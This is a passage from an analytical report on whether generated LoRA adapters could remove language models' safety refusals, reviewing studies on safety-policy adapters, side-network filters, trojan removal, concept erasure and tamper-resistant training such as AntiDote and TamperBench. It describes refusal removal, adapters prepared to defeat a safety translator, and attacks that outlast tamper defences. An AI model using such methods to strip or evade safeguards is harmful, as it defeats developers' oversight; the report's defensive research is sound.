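In practice, though, generated adapters usually fall well short of the ceiling set by prompting. Doc-to-LoRA reached only about 48% of the prompted score on MultiFieldQA and 53% on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. Doubling the adapter's rank to 16 raised its score on SQuAD from 81% to 90% of the prompted score. Better generators will probably get closer to the ceiling, which for someone seeking to remove refusals is whatever a prompt can already achieve. A perfect distilled generator would save the user from including a working jailbreak prompt each time, but if no jailbreak prompt works, the objective does not train the generator to do better.

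### Behaviours outside the training set

End-to-end training and reconstruction training don't use such a teacher. The generator learns from correct answers in the first and from finished adapters in the second, so what it can produce depends on which tasks those answers or adapters cover.

The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA's 479 training tasks came from Super Natural Instructions, an ordinary collection of language tasks. If none of the examples contains a harmful request, the objective neither rewards nor penalizes refusing one, so the generator has no training signal that connects a description of complying with harmful requests to an adapter that produces that behavior. It could still produce such an adapter, but only by generalizing from other tasks.

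Some evidence suggests that generators have a narrow range. Yang and colleagues found that generated adapters for different documents point in similar directions, a sign that an unusual text may get an adapter much like the usual ones. A result from Hotsko and colleagues fits this, although they conclude from it that the generator had not collapsed into producing one average adapter. They subtracted the average from 52 generated adapters and compared each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarities ranged from −1 to 1, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.94.

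That conclusion is right, but the standard deviation of 0.94 is remarkably high. For the similarities to vary that much around an average of about zero, nearly all of them must be close to 1 or −1. If the adapters varied equally in k independent directions, the average squared similarity would be about 1/k. Here it is 0.94² + 0.01², or about 0.88, which corresponds to roughly 1.1 directions. The adapters therefore seem to differ from their average mostly along a single line. A generator like that could adjust how much of one general change each repository gets, but it would have little ability to produce an entirely different kind of behaviour. Code repositories are fairly similar to one another, so a generator trained on more varied material may produce a wider range of changes.

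Other experiments show generators performing well on data outside their training. Liang and colleagues trained a generator on common-sense datasets and gave it prompts from a science dataset. The adapter it generated scored 45.3%, compared with 35.6% for the adapters it was trained on. (They report an improvement of 8.7 points, but the difference is 9.7.) Both are question-answering tasks, so the change is modest.

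Doc-to-LoRA's results are more striking. Charakorn and colleagues used only text to train the version that takes its input from Gemma 3 4B. Yet with adapters generated from photographs, Gemma 2 2B chose the correct label out of ten for 75% of the photographs, compared with 10% by guessing. The system also carried over some information when the researchers gave it questions instead of documents. On these unfamiliar inputs, half-trained versions produced 38.5% of the correct words in the answers when trained by distillation, compared with 23.5% when trained end-to-end. So distillation, the objective that should preserve refusals best, also generalized furthest in this comparison.

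The photograph experiment is the main reason for caution about claiming that a generator can produce only the behaviours in its training set. But the experiment widened the range of inputs without changing the generator's job, which was still to pass on information that another model had extracted. Removing refusals requires a change that works against the base model's training, and Doc-to-LoRA had much more trouble with that kind of change in the tests on contradicted facts.

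### Refusals lost by accident

A generator could weaken a model's refusals without anyone asking it to, as fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does. The argument that a generator can't produce a behaviour absent from its training doesn't rule out this kind of unintended damage.

Making adapters easier to generate leads to more such accidents, even if each generated adapter is no more dangerous than an ordinary one. If a fraction q of adapters weakens refusals, a company that generates N of them can expect qN unsafe versions of its model. At an assumed rate of 1 in 100, a company with 10,000 adapters would have about 100 unsafe ones and would not know which they were. The company might never make that many adapters if it had to train each one separately.

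Testing every adapter would catch many of the failures but remove much of the saving. If a safety test costs t, an ordinary adapter costs f + t and a generated one costs g + t after meta-training. The break-even point stays the same because t cancels out, but if t is 1 unit in the earlier example, the saving on each additional adapter falls from 99% to about 50%. Running a model on a thousand or more harmful requests also takes far longer than the fraction of a second it takes to generate the adapter, so a company that chose a generator for its speed will be tempted to skip the test.

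Accidental loss of safety fine-tuning mainly harms honest users and their customers, since someone who wants an unsafe model can make one deliberately. The risk is therefore a reliability problem for customized products, and it could be substantial even if generators give deliberate misusers almost nothing new.

### One builder and many users

The break-even calculation shows which method costs least in total, but people often build and publish software without expecting to recover the cost. If one group pays for meta-training and releases the generator, nobody else has to pay M. Each user then compares only g with f, and because g is smaller, the generator costs them less from the first adapter onwards.

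M may not be a serious obstacle for the builder either. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, Doc-to-LoRA's 960 chip-hours would cost $2,880. That excludes salaries, failed attempts and data preparation, but a capable group could afford it. Sakana AI has released code for both of its systems, so another group could build on that code.

Such a group could also choose training material for the behaviour it wanted, which removes the objection that ordinary task collections contain nothing about complying with harmful requests. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) applies generated adapters to safety policies, so researchers are already targeting safety behaviour, though to strengthen it.

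This is the strongest argument that generators could matter to misuse, but to train one for a behaviour, the group needs answers that display the behaviour, adapters that produce it or a teacher model that already has it. A group with any of these could generally publish one modified model instead, which would be cheaper and would give every user a model that complies with requests in general. The generator adds something only if users want variations that the group did not think of or chose not to make.

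At the assumed prices, 1,000 users who each want a different change would spend a total of 510 units with a shared generator, compared with 1,000 units with ordinary fine-tuning. The saving would be much larger for users who lack the skill to fine-tune. If all 1,000 want the same change, they can share one ordinary adapter, which costs 1 unit plus downloads. The threat from a shared generator therefore depends on how varied the demand is, and there is little evidence about that.

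A single generator would be easier to distribute than a thousand adapters. A hosting site would also have only one item to take down, but people who had already copied the generator could keep making adapters for its base model.

The same arithmetic is more favourable to people who want to add safeguards. Different companies want different rules, and *Compliance2LoRA* is designed to produce adapters for any subset of a set of policies. Ten policies have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so training an ordinary adapter for each would cost 1,023 units at the assumed prices, about twice as much as producing them with a generator. A company could spend less by training one adapter per policy and adding them together, if they did not interfere with one another. If they did, demand for customized safety would be large and varied enough to make a generator worthwhile, whereas removing refusals in general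 needs only one change.

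## Experiments that apply generators to safety behaviour

No published experiment appears to have used a text-conditioned weight generator to remove refusals that a base model learned in safety fine-tuning. Someone may have tried this privately, but ordinary fine-tuning is so cheap that few people would have a reason to. *vSFT*, published in November 2026, lists tasks, documents, code repositories and agent skills as the uses of generated adapters up to then. A defence called AntiDote generates hostile adapters while training the model it protects, but it generates them from the model's activations, not from text.

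Researchers have mostly used generators to add or restore safety behaviour. One of their systems can also remove it, which provides the closest thing to direct evidence that a generator could undo a released model's safety fine-tuning.

### Safety policies that can be switched off

In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang of the University of Maryland start from the problem of a company whose customers need different rules, perhaps because of their age or country. The company writes a safety policy for each subject, such as violence, privacy or misinformation. Each policy has an objective and some rules about when to refuse and when to give a safer answer instead. The generator then produces an adapter for whichever policies apply to a customer:

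1. A frozen embedding model converts each policy into a vector.
2. Attention layers combine these vectors into one. To switch a policy off, the company masks its vector so that it contributes nothing.
3. A small feed-forward network turns the combined vector into A and B for seven kinds of matrix.

All the model's layers share the same seven pairs of matrices, so the generator has little to output. The base models were two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Both came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion.

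The base model wrote the training answers, responding to each harmful request four times: with the relevant policy in its prompt, with no policies, with all of them, and with all except the relevant one. The generator learned to produce adapters that made the model give the same answers with no policy in the prompt. A second stage trained the generator on pairs of answers with direct preference optimization. The preferred answer was the one written with the relevant policy when that policy was on, and the other one when it was off, so this stage explicitly trained the generator to withdraw a policy.

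The table shows the share of answers that a version of Llama Guard judged safe on a test set held back from the training collection.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| All policies in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the policies | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Generated adapter, all policies on | 0.901 | 0.976 |

For the larger model, the adapter cut unsafe answers from 20% to 2.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well, so the generator's main advantage is that one system covers every set of policies. It also saves computation, because each request took 577 tokens on average, compared with 2,082 when the policies were in the prompt.

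In a separate comparison of training data, Pathmanathan and Huang switched off the policy relevant to each request, using generators that had gone through only the first stage of training. With that policy off, the larger model's safety rate was 0.909 on the same test set and 0.868 on DAN, another collection of harmful requests.

The difference between 0.909 and 0.976 combines the effect of the switch with that of the extra training, because the 0.976 comes from a generator that had completed both stages. For DAN, the only results with the policies on are in a chart broken down by category. One of the two tables may also contain a mistake, because the pair 0.875 and 0.936 appears in both. One table gives these values for the base models with all policies in the prompt, and the other gives them for generators trained on part of the data and tested with the relevant policy off.

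Even without an exact figure, the experiment shows that a generator can withdraw compliance it added itself, but not that it can remove refusals built into the base model. With every policy off, the generator learned to favour the base model's default answer, so the training never pushed it towards behaviour less safe than that. This is the inheritance argument again, applied to written answers instead of output probabilities.

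The results by category fit this reading. Switching off the policy on physical violence made little difference to safety, which Pathmanathan and Huang attribute to the base model's own training. Switching off the policy on sexual content also left the model's answers safe, although the model mentioned that policy less often in its reasoning.

### Combinations absent from training

The training data covered eight categories of harm, each with a policy that could be on or off, giving 256 possible combinations. The generator was trained only on combinations with all policies on, all off, one on, or one off. To test whether it could handle others, Pathmanathan and Huang switched off two policies at once and had another language model count the answers whose reasoning mentioned each policy. The table gives the counts for the larger model before and after the two policies were switched off.

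| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and privacy | 266 → 61 | 172 → 81 | 97 → 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 266 → 75 | 172 → 183 | 97 → 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 266 → 359 | 172 → 79 | 97 → 66 |

Mentions of the disabled policies fell in every case, though often by only a third or a half. Mentions of the remaining policy usually stayed about the same, but mentions of the misinformation policy rose 35% when the other two were off. Models fine-tuned separately for each combination were no more precise. When the researchers trained one without the misinformation and privacy policies, its mentions of the sexual content policy also fell, from 89 to 46.

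These counts cover only what the model wrote while reasoning, and a model can stop citing a policy and still refuse. The tests also recombined policies that the generator had seen in training. None used a rule written in new words, as someone trying to change a model's behaviour by describing the change would do. With so few policy texts in training, the generator may have learned to turn each policy on or off while learning very little about what the policies mean.

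### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, a company would normally have to train the model again to restore them. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a generator that outputs a small "side network", which runs next to the fine-tuned model without changing its weights. The side network gives each request a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers.

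The input is a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model. The user runs 50 ordinary prompts from the model's own field through it and averages the activations at the end of the prompt in each layer l:

a_l = (h_l(x₁) + … + h_l(x₅₀)) / 50

The generator produces the side network from these averages in under a minute on one chip. The side network has 3% to 4% as many parameters as the model it protects.

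To train the generator, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on 22 harmless datasets and trained a side network for each fine-tuned model in the ordinary way. The generator learned partly by reconstructing those side networks and partly by producing side networks that sorted requests correctly. They held back four datasets at a time, 12 in all, for testing. The table shows average rates of harmful answers over those 12.

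| Model and test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the side network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

Average accuracy on the models' own tasks fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. But two of the Llama versions, including one that sorts news articles, lost more than three points. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose filter with 12 billion parameters, missed 6.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 6.7% of those in HEx-PHI.

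The models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning because the side network adds a filter. The models' own refusals remain as weak as fine-tuning left them. A filter can score well on safety by refusing too much. The accuracy tests would reveal a side network that blocked ordinary questions, but they don't cover harmless questions that sound dangerous.

It is also unclear how much generating a separate side network for each model helps. A side network generated for a model fine-tuned with LoRA worked unchanged on a fully fine-tuned version of the same model, cutting harmful answers from 14.6% to 0.1%. When the researchers left out the prompts from the model's own field, accuracy fell by 1.5 points and harmful answers rose only to 0.3%. A single side network, trained once and attached to every version, might have done nearly as well, but the published comparisons don't include one.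 The same question arose for Text-to-LoRA, where one shared adapter achieved most of the benefit.

The generator works with only one base model. Aliev and colleagues tested it only on models that had lost their refusals by accident, not against anyone trying to evade the side network.

### Repairing an adapter somebody else made

The second way to generate a repair is to change the adapter itself. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues consider people who download an adapter for a field such as medicine or law but have no access to the data it was trained on. The paper's system, NeWTral, takes the adapter as input and outputs a safer version in one pass.

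The generator learned from pairs of adapters. One adapter in each pair was trained only on material from a professional field, and the other was trained on the same material plus examples of safe answers. The base models had been pretrained but not safety fine-tuned, so any refusals by the combined model came from the adapter. Harmful requests succeeded 69.8% of the time with the adapters trained only on professional material, and 1.4% of the time with those also trained on safe answers.

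Arazzi and colleagues compared the corrections that plain adapters for eight fields would have needed. The corrections were almost perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, so the weight change that would make a medical adapter safe has little in common with the one that would make a legal adapter safe. This is a good case for a generator because every adapter needs a different correction, unlike removing refusals in general, which takes a single change.

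A cruder version of the translator moved all adapters towards nearly the same safe point, which raised the average similarity between fields from 0.034 to 0.909. Refusals returned, but much of the expertise disappeared, and accuracy fell by 23 points on average. A gentler version preserved the expertise but left more harmful answers. NeWTral blends the two versions in proportions set separately for each matrix of the adapter.

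Across seven base models, the blend reduced the success rate of harmful requests from about 70% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. It worked less well on the larger Llama and Qwen models. Averaged over the researchers' three measures, harmful requests still succeeded about 7% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 21% on the 70B version. For Qwen2.5, the rates were about 17% at 7B and 23% at 72B. Gemma showed no such pattern, but its larger version has only 27B parameters.

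Results on adapters from outside the laboratory were weaker. With 14 adapters from the public Hugging Face Hub, coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. With one adapter made to strip refusals, they fell from 80% to 42%. However, the researchers attached that adapter to a base model without safety fine-tuning, which had no refusals to strip, and didn't test it on the safety-tuned model it was made for. The result therefore doesn't show that a generator can undo the deliberate removal of refusals.

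Another experiment tested a publisher who has a copy of NeWTral and prepares an adapter to defeat it. After translation, the prepared adapter led the model to answer 85.0% of harmful questions. Without the preparation, the same adapter led it to answer 82.5% before translation and 2.5% after. So NeWTral works well on adapters that are unsafe through carelessness, but offers almost no protection against a publisher who knows how to defeat it. The preparation does leave a trace in the weights that a hosting site could look for.

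### Carrying a correction to other models

Each of these systems needs a separately trained generator for every base model. Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *TeleLoRA*, which deals with removing trojans, hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that a particular phrase triggers. Examples for removing one model's trojan are of limited use on another model with a different trojan, so the researchers wanted a generator that could learn from several models and then remove the trojan from a new one.

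Their generator takes a layer's activations on about 50 sample texts and outputs two thin matrices, U and V. The layer then computes

y = W(I + VᵀU)x + b

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out gives W + (WVᵀ)U in place of W, so this is a LoRA adapter with B = WVᵀ and A = U. The generator never outputs B directly. It also applies the same rule to every position in the activation vectors, however many there are, so it can produce adapters for layers of any width. This removes the mismatch in dimensions that ties most generators to one base model.

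Lin and colleagues trained the generator on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, then entered it in a public benchmark of 21 models whose architectures and triggers the organizers kept secret. The benchmark's main score multiplies the proportional fall in the trojan's success rate by the share of general knowledge the model keeps, so a perfect score is 1. The generator scored 0.51, close to the best competing entry, but it was far from eliminating the trojans, which still worked 59% of the time after treatment. The 0.51 is probably an average of separate scores for each model, because a fall to 59% from at most 100% is a reduction of no more than 41%.

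A second experiment on jailbreaks used eight models, each with training examples for five of 40 jailbreaks, and tested whether each model would also learn to resist the other 35. The generator did slightly better than ordinary adapters, with a perplexity of 10.96, compared with 11.31 for adapters trained on each model's own five jailbreaks and 11.86 for adapters trained on all 40. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct answers. The researchers did not report how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

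Safety corrections can thus partly transfer between models, even without retraining part of the generator. The method currently leaves most trojans working, but if it improved, it would make it easier to refit a generator to each new release.

### Removing something described in words

The safety experiment most like removal from a text description was done on image models. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that takes a prompt's embedding and outputs an adapter for the image model. If the prompt names a forbidden concept, the adapter suppresses it and the model draws something else. For other prompts, the adapter is close to zero.

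Image models of this kind start from noise and remove it step by step, predicting at each step what noise to take away. Let ε(c) be the base model's prediction for the forbidden concept c, and ε(m) its prediction for a harmless substitute m. The adapted model should predict

ε(m) − γ(ε(c) − ε(m))

where γ sets how strongly to push away from c. Suppose one number in the prediction is 1.0 for "cat" and 0.4 for "forest", and γ is 0.5. The target is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.1, which lies beyond "forest" on the side away from "cat".

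Reconstruction training would have required a finished adapter for every concept. Wójcik and colleagues instead gave the generator a second input, a step number s, and trained it to imitate the path that ordinary fine-tuning would take:

H(c, s + 1) − H(c, s) ≈ −η∇L

The right-hand side is one ordinary fine-tuning step from the current adapter, where L is the error against the target above and η is the step size. In use, the generator goes directly to the last step.

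A nudity detector found 743 exposed body parts in pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image model, made from 4,703 test prompts. With generated adapters, the count fell to 8, and the quality of unrelated pictures stayed the same. In Flux, a newer and larger model, the count fell from 605 to 32. One generator also suppressed 100 celebrities at once. A face detector recognized them in 0.46% of the pictures made from prompts requesting them, while 86% of the pictures of other celebrities remained recognizable.

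The generator handled words it had not seen in training. After it learned to suppress aeroplanes, ships and birds, synonyms for them produced a recognizable object only 8% of the time, down from 85%. The researchers also tried two methods of writing prompts to bring nudity back, with 95 prompts each, and only one prompt succeeded.

These adapters overrode what the base model had learned in pretraining, which Doc-to-LoRA's adapters often failed to do when a document contradicted a famous fact. This is probably because Doc-to-LoRA was never trained on contradictions, whereas this generator was trained to override the base model on forbidden concepts and leave it unchanged on others. The weakness reported in *The Override Gap* may therefore be specific to generators trained on ordinary documents, and it would be unwise to rely on it as protection against a generator trained to override the base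 model.

The parallel with refusals has limits. The generator learned to suppress concepts that its developers chose, and its success with synonyms shows only that it generalizes to closely related concepts. Suppressing one kind of picture is also a narrower task than changing how a language model responds to every harmful request.

The nearest equivalent for language models changes the model's activations rather than its weights. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) turn a written instruction, such as to answer in C++ syntax, into a vector that they add to the activations as the model runs. They trained the generator on about 16,000 instructions and tested it on 500 new ones, with marks from 0 to 2 for following the instruction, answering the question and writing fluently. On Gemma 2 9B, the combined score was 0.93, compared with 1.09 for putting the instruction in the prompt.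 Ordinary LoRA adapters scored 0.60, even though they were trained on the instructions used to test them.

Performance rose steadily with the number of training instructions. A generator trained on enough different descriptions can evidently produce a new behaviour from its description alone. The tests in *Compliance2LoRA* could not show this because they used only a handful of policies. Sun and colleagues tested ordinary topics and styles, not refusals, but they warn that people could use steering to get around a model's safety mechanisms. However, the vector generator did worse than a plain prompt, and a person whose prompts already fail to get past a model's refusals would need it to do better than prompting.

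### Who decides whether to use the safeguard

Generators may make safety training easier to reproduce as well as to vary. A business with thousands of customized models could run every adapter through a translator like NeWTral without first finding out which models no longer refused harmful requests. The average loss of 3.7 points of accuracy would affect the harmless adapters too, so the business might still prefer to test first. A small developer with no safety data could attach a generated side network in a minute. *UnHype* comes with code and configuration files, so others can train the generator for concepts they choose.

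These safeguards work only if the person who holds the weights wants them. That person can leave out the side network from *HyperSafe* as easily as any other filter. They can also leave out the image adapters, which have to be generated again for each prompt and can't be merged permanently into the model as a single change. A developer could prevent this by merging an adapter from *Compliance2LoRA* into the weights before release, but Pathmanathan and Huang tested their adapters only with harmful requests, not against further fine-tuning.

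The off switch in *Compliance2LoRA* also gives a misuser no new ability, because anyone who holds the adapter can remove it and get back the base model, with whatever refusals that model has.

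## Defences trained against generated adapters

A developer that wants a safeguard to stay in a released model has to build it into the weights, because users can leave off anything separate, such as the side networks of Aliev and colleagues. Ordinary safety fine-tuning does change the weights, but it is easy to undo. Researchers have therefore tried tamper-resistant training, which aims to make a model's safety behaviour survive deliberate changes to its weights. One such method, AntiDote, uses a weight generator in place of a person trying to remove the safeguards.

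### Preparing for the worst change

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, write tamper resistance as a min-max problem. Let θ stand for the model's weights, and let A be any change that an opponent might make to them, such as a fine-tuning run. The developer looks for the weights

θ* = argmin over θ of [ max over A of L_harm(A(θ)) ], subject to L_cap(θ) ≤ ε

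L_harm is high when the model is more likely to give harmful answers than safe ones, so the inner maximum is the harm after the opponent's most successful change. The developer chooses the weights that minimise this worst-case harm. L_cap measures errors on ordinary tasks, and the condition keeps it below a limit ε, because otherwise a model that could do nothing would be an optimal solution.

Suppose the opponent can choose from three changes. Depending on the change, model X would then give harmful answers to 5%, 10% or 80% of harmful requests, and model Y to 30%, 35% or 40%. X is safer on average, but the min-max rule selects Y because an opponent who can try all three changes will keep the one that works best.

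A real attacker has many options, and finding the most damaging one takes a full fine-tuning run. The result goes out of date as soon as the developer adjusts the weights. If the developer's training takes 15,000 steps and each simulated attack takes 300, running a new attack at every step adds 4.5 million steps. The developer also needs to know how a small change to the original weights would affect the outcome of the attack. Calculating this exactly requires tracing the effect through every step of the attack, so existing methods approximate it. Sanyal and colleagues warn that the approximation may underestimate the threat.

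Earlier methods save computation by simulating weaker attacks. TAR simulates a short series of fine-tuning steps, and Booster simulates one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates a long attack but reuses the result. It records how the attack changes the weights, then trains the model for the next 1,000 steps to answer safely with that change added. Over 15 rounds, this takes 4,500 attack steps instead of 4.5 million. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety fine-tuning and 2.5 hours for TAR.

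### A generator in place of the opponent

AntiDote replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork that outputs a harmful LoRA adapter in one forward pass. (It is unrelated to a 2024 method, also named Antidote, that repairs models after fine-tuning.) According to Sanyal and colleagues, this pass is orders of magnitude faster than a single step of fine-tuning. Because the generator is a neural network, the developer can calculate directly how a change in the protected model would affect the adapter, without approximating a long attack.

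The generator and the model train in turns, with one held fixed while the other learns. The generator first learns to produce more damaging adapters for the model, and then the model learns to answer safely even with those adapters attached. If the generator never changed, the model would learn to resist that one attack and little else.

The protected model learns through a LoRA adapter of its own, which the developer would have to merge into the weights before release. For each harmful request, the training data contain a safe answer and a harmful one. With the generated adapter attached, let s be the log-probability of the safe answer minus that of the harmful one. The safety loss is

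L_safe = −log σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

If the generated adapter makes the harmful answer more likely than the safe one, with s = −2, the loss is about 2.13. If the safe answer remains more likely, with s = 2, the loss is about 0.13. Training therefore pushes the model towards weights that keep the safe answer more likely even with the adapter applied.

Sanyal and colleagues train usefulness separately, after removing the generated adapter. The total loss is

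L = L_safe + 0.8 L_CE + 0.3 L_KL

L_CE measures errors on ordinary instructions and mathematics problems. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and those of the original model, so it discourages unnecessary changes. Both terms were calculated without the harmful adapter attached. Calculating them with it attached would have trained the model to be useful in a damaged state that no ordinary user would run, and the damage would have differed in every round.

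They tested the method on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They compared it with standard fine-tuning, an unlearning method called RMU, and four defences against tampering (TAR, Booster, RepNoise and Vaccine). They fine-tuned each protected model on mostly harmless data with some harmful examples mixed in, then used a classifier to judge its answers to harmful requests. The harmful score is the percentage judged unsafe. The averages in the last row are calculated from the ten published scores.

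| Model | Standard fine-tuning | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.6B | 31.5 | 24.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Average of all ten | 38.6 | 29.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 |

On Gemma 3 27B, AntiDote reduced the harmful score by 78% compared with standard fine-tuning. It beat Booster by only about two points on average, and Booster did slightly better on Aya Expanse.

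In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the protected models on four standard benchmarks. AntiDote had an average harmful score of 6.3 and average accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 7.3 and 65.8% for Booster. The harmfulness test has 1,300 requests, so one point is about 13 answers. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, Booster had the lower harmful score, at 6.5 compared with 8.8 for AntiDote. It is also unclear whether the four-benchmark test measured safety lost by accident. The table's caption describes the benchmarks as benign, but the text says that the fine-tuning data again included harmful examples.

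### Implications for text-conditioned generators

The model trained against generated adapters also resisted ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the adapters imitated a real attack reasonably well. This is indirect evidence that a hypernetwork can find weight changes that weaken refusals, but the main results don't include how often the generated adapters succeeded on their own.

AntiDote's generator also differs greatly from Text-to-LoRA. It produces an adapter based on the model's activations as the model processes a harmful prompt, so a user can't specify a behaviour by describing it in words. The generator is trained on pairs of safe and harmful answers, and anyone who has such data could fine-tune the model directly. The developer has no reason to release the generator, since it is used only to train the model.

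No published work tests a model protected by AntiDote against a text-conditioned generator that someone else built. AntiDote might resist such a generator better than it resists fine-tuning in general. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* groups it with defences designed mainly for small, constrained changes such as LoRA, and generated adapters are changes of this kind. A defence that blocked every low-rank adapter but failed against full fine-tuning would make generators less useful for removing safeguards than existing methods.

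A weight generator works with only one base model, so someone who wanted a generator for a protected model would have to meta-train it after the release, using the protected weights. By then the developer has finished training the defence, and the new generator might find harmful adapters that AntiDote's own generator never produced.

### How earlier defences fared when others tested them

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, far more than independent tests have confirmed. Casper and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because each method prepares the model for only a small class of attacks.

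*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the University of Waterloo's announcement, included five models with defences that their original developers had trained into them. For each model and each of nine kinds of tampering, the researchers searched for the most harmful tampered version that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a general knowledge test. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the answers helped. All five defended models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

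TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves. On two widely used models, Booster and three other methods left average harmfulness within 0.04 of its level without a defence. The researchers then tuned Booster for a weaker attack that used little harmful data and few training steps. Against that attack, it cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned and untuned versions both failed, with scores of at least 0.82 on every model.

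Booster was AntiDote's closest competitor in the tests by Sanyal and colleagues, where it cut the average harmful score from 38.6 to 9.6. But Booster failed almost completely in another test, so AntiDote's lead of a point or two over it gives little assurance that AntiDote would withstand a determined attacker.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give a general reason why such defences might fail. They surveyed fifteen defences, including AntiDote, and found that each prepares the model for a limited kind of attack, such as changes up to a certain size or a short simulated fine-tuning run. The developer must choose a defence before release, but someone with the weights can decide afterwards how long to keep training. The theory behind PATCHER is consistent with this, because its bound on the error in the developer's training signal grows as real attacks become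 longer than the simulated ones.

Zloczower and colleagues tested the idea by applying six defences, not including AntiDote, to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and continuing the same fine-tuning attack for longer. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 under the most aggressive of three settings, the protected models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model.

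One defence, VAA, held up on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07. But the protected model was much less capable before any attack, averaging 42.5% on ordinary tests compared with 66.4% for the unprotected one. VAA might also have failed under a longer attack than those tested.

Some of the six defences allow harmful training to succeed but are meant to ruin the model's general ability in the process. With one of these, CTRAP, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while its average on ordinary tests fell only from 57% to 50%, a loss an attacker would probably accept.

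PATCHER appears to protect better than earlier methods against full fine-tuning, though only its developers have published results for it. After an attack on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, harmful requests from one collection succeeded 18.2% of the time with PATCHER, 56.0% with ordinary safety fine-tuning and 91.2% with TAR. The benefit shrank when the attack used data unlike that in the simulation. With one such dataset, the success rate was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary safety fine-tuning. Protection also weakened with more attack data.

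So far, then, tamper-resistant training has not made ordinary fine-tuning expensive enough to give anyone a reason to build a weight generator instead.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

All these defences try to keep a model refusing harmful requests. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data to try to prevent the model from learning it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats, which made up 8% to 10% of the collection. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In another, for the last phase of pretraining, they used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that had been flagged. The filtering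 took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests and much worse on questions related to biological threats. They still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

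That fine-tuning still took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 at the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text would be a more serious obstacle than computation. The public collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and it is only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

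A text-conditioned generator needs no training data from the user, but it can supply the missing facts only if they are in its own parameters. A short description, such as those given to Text-to-LoRA, doesn't contain them, and neither does a filtered base model. Whoever meta-trained the generator would therefore have needed the dangerous text first.

### How durable the ignorance is

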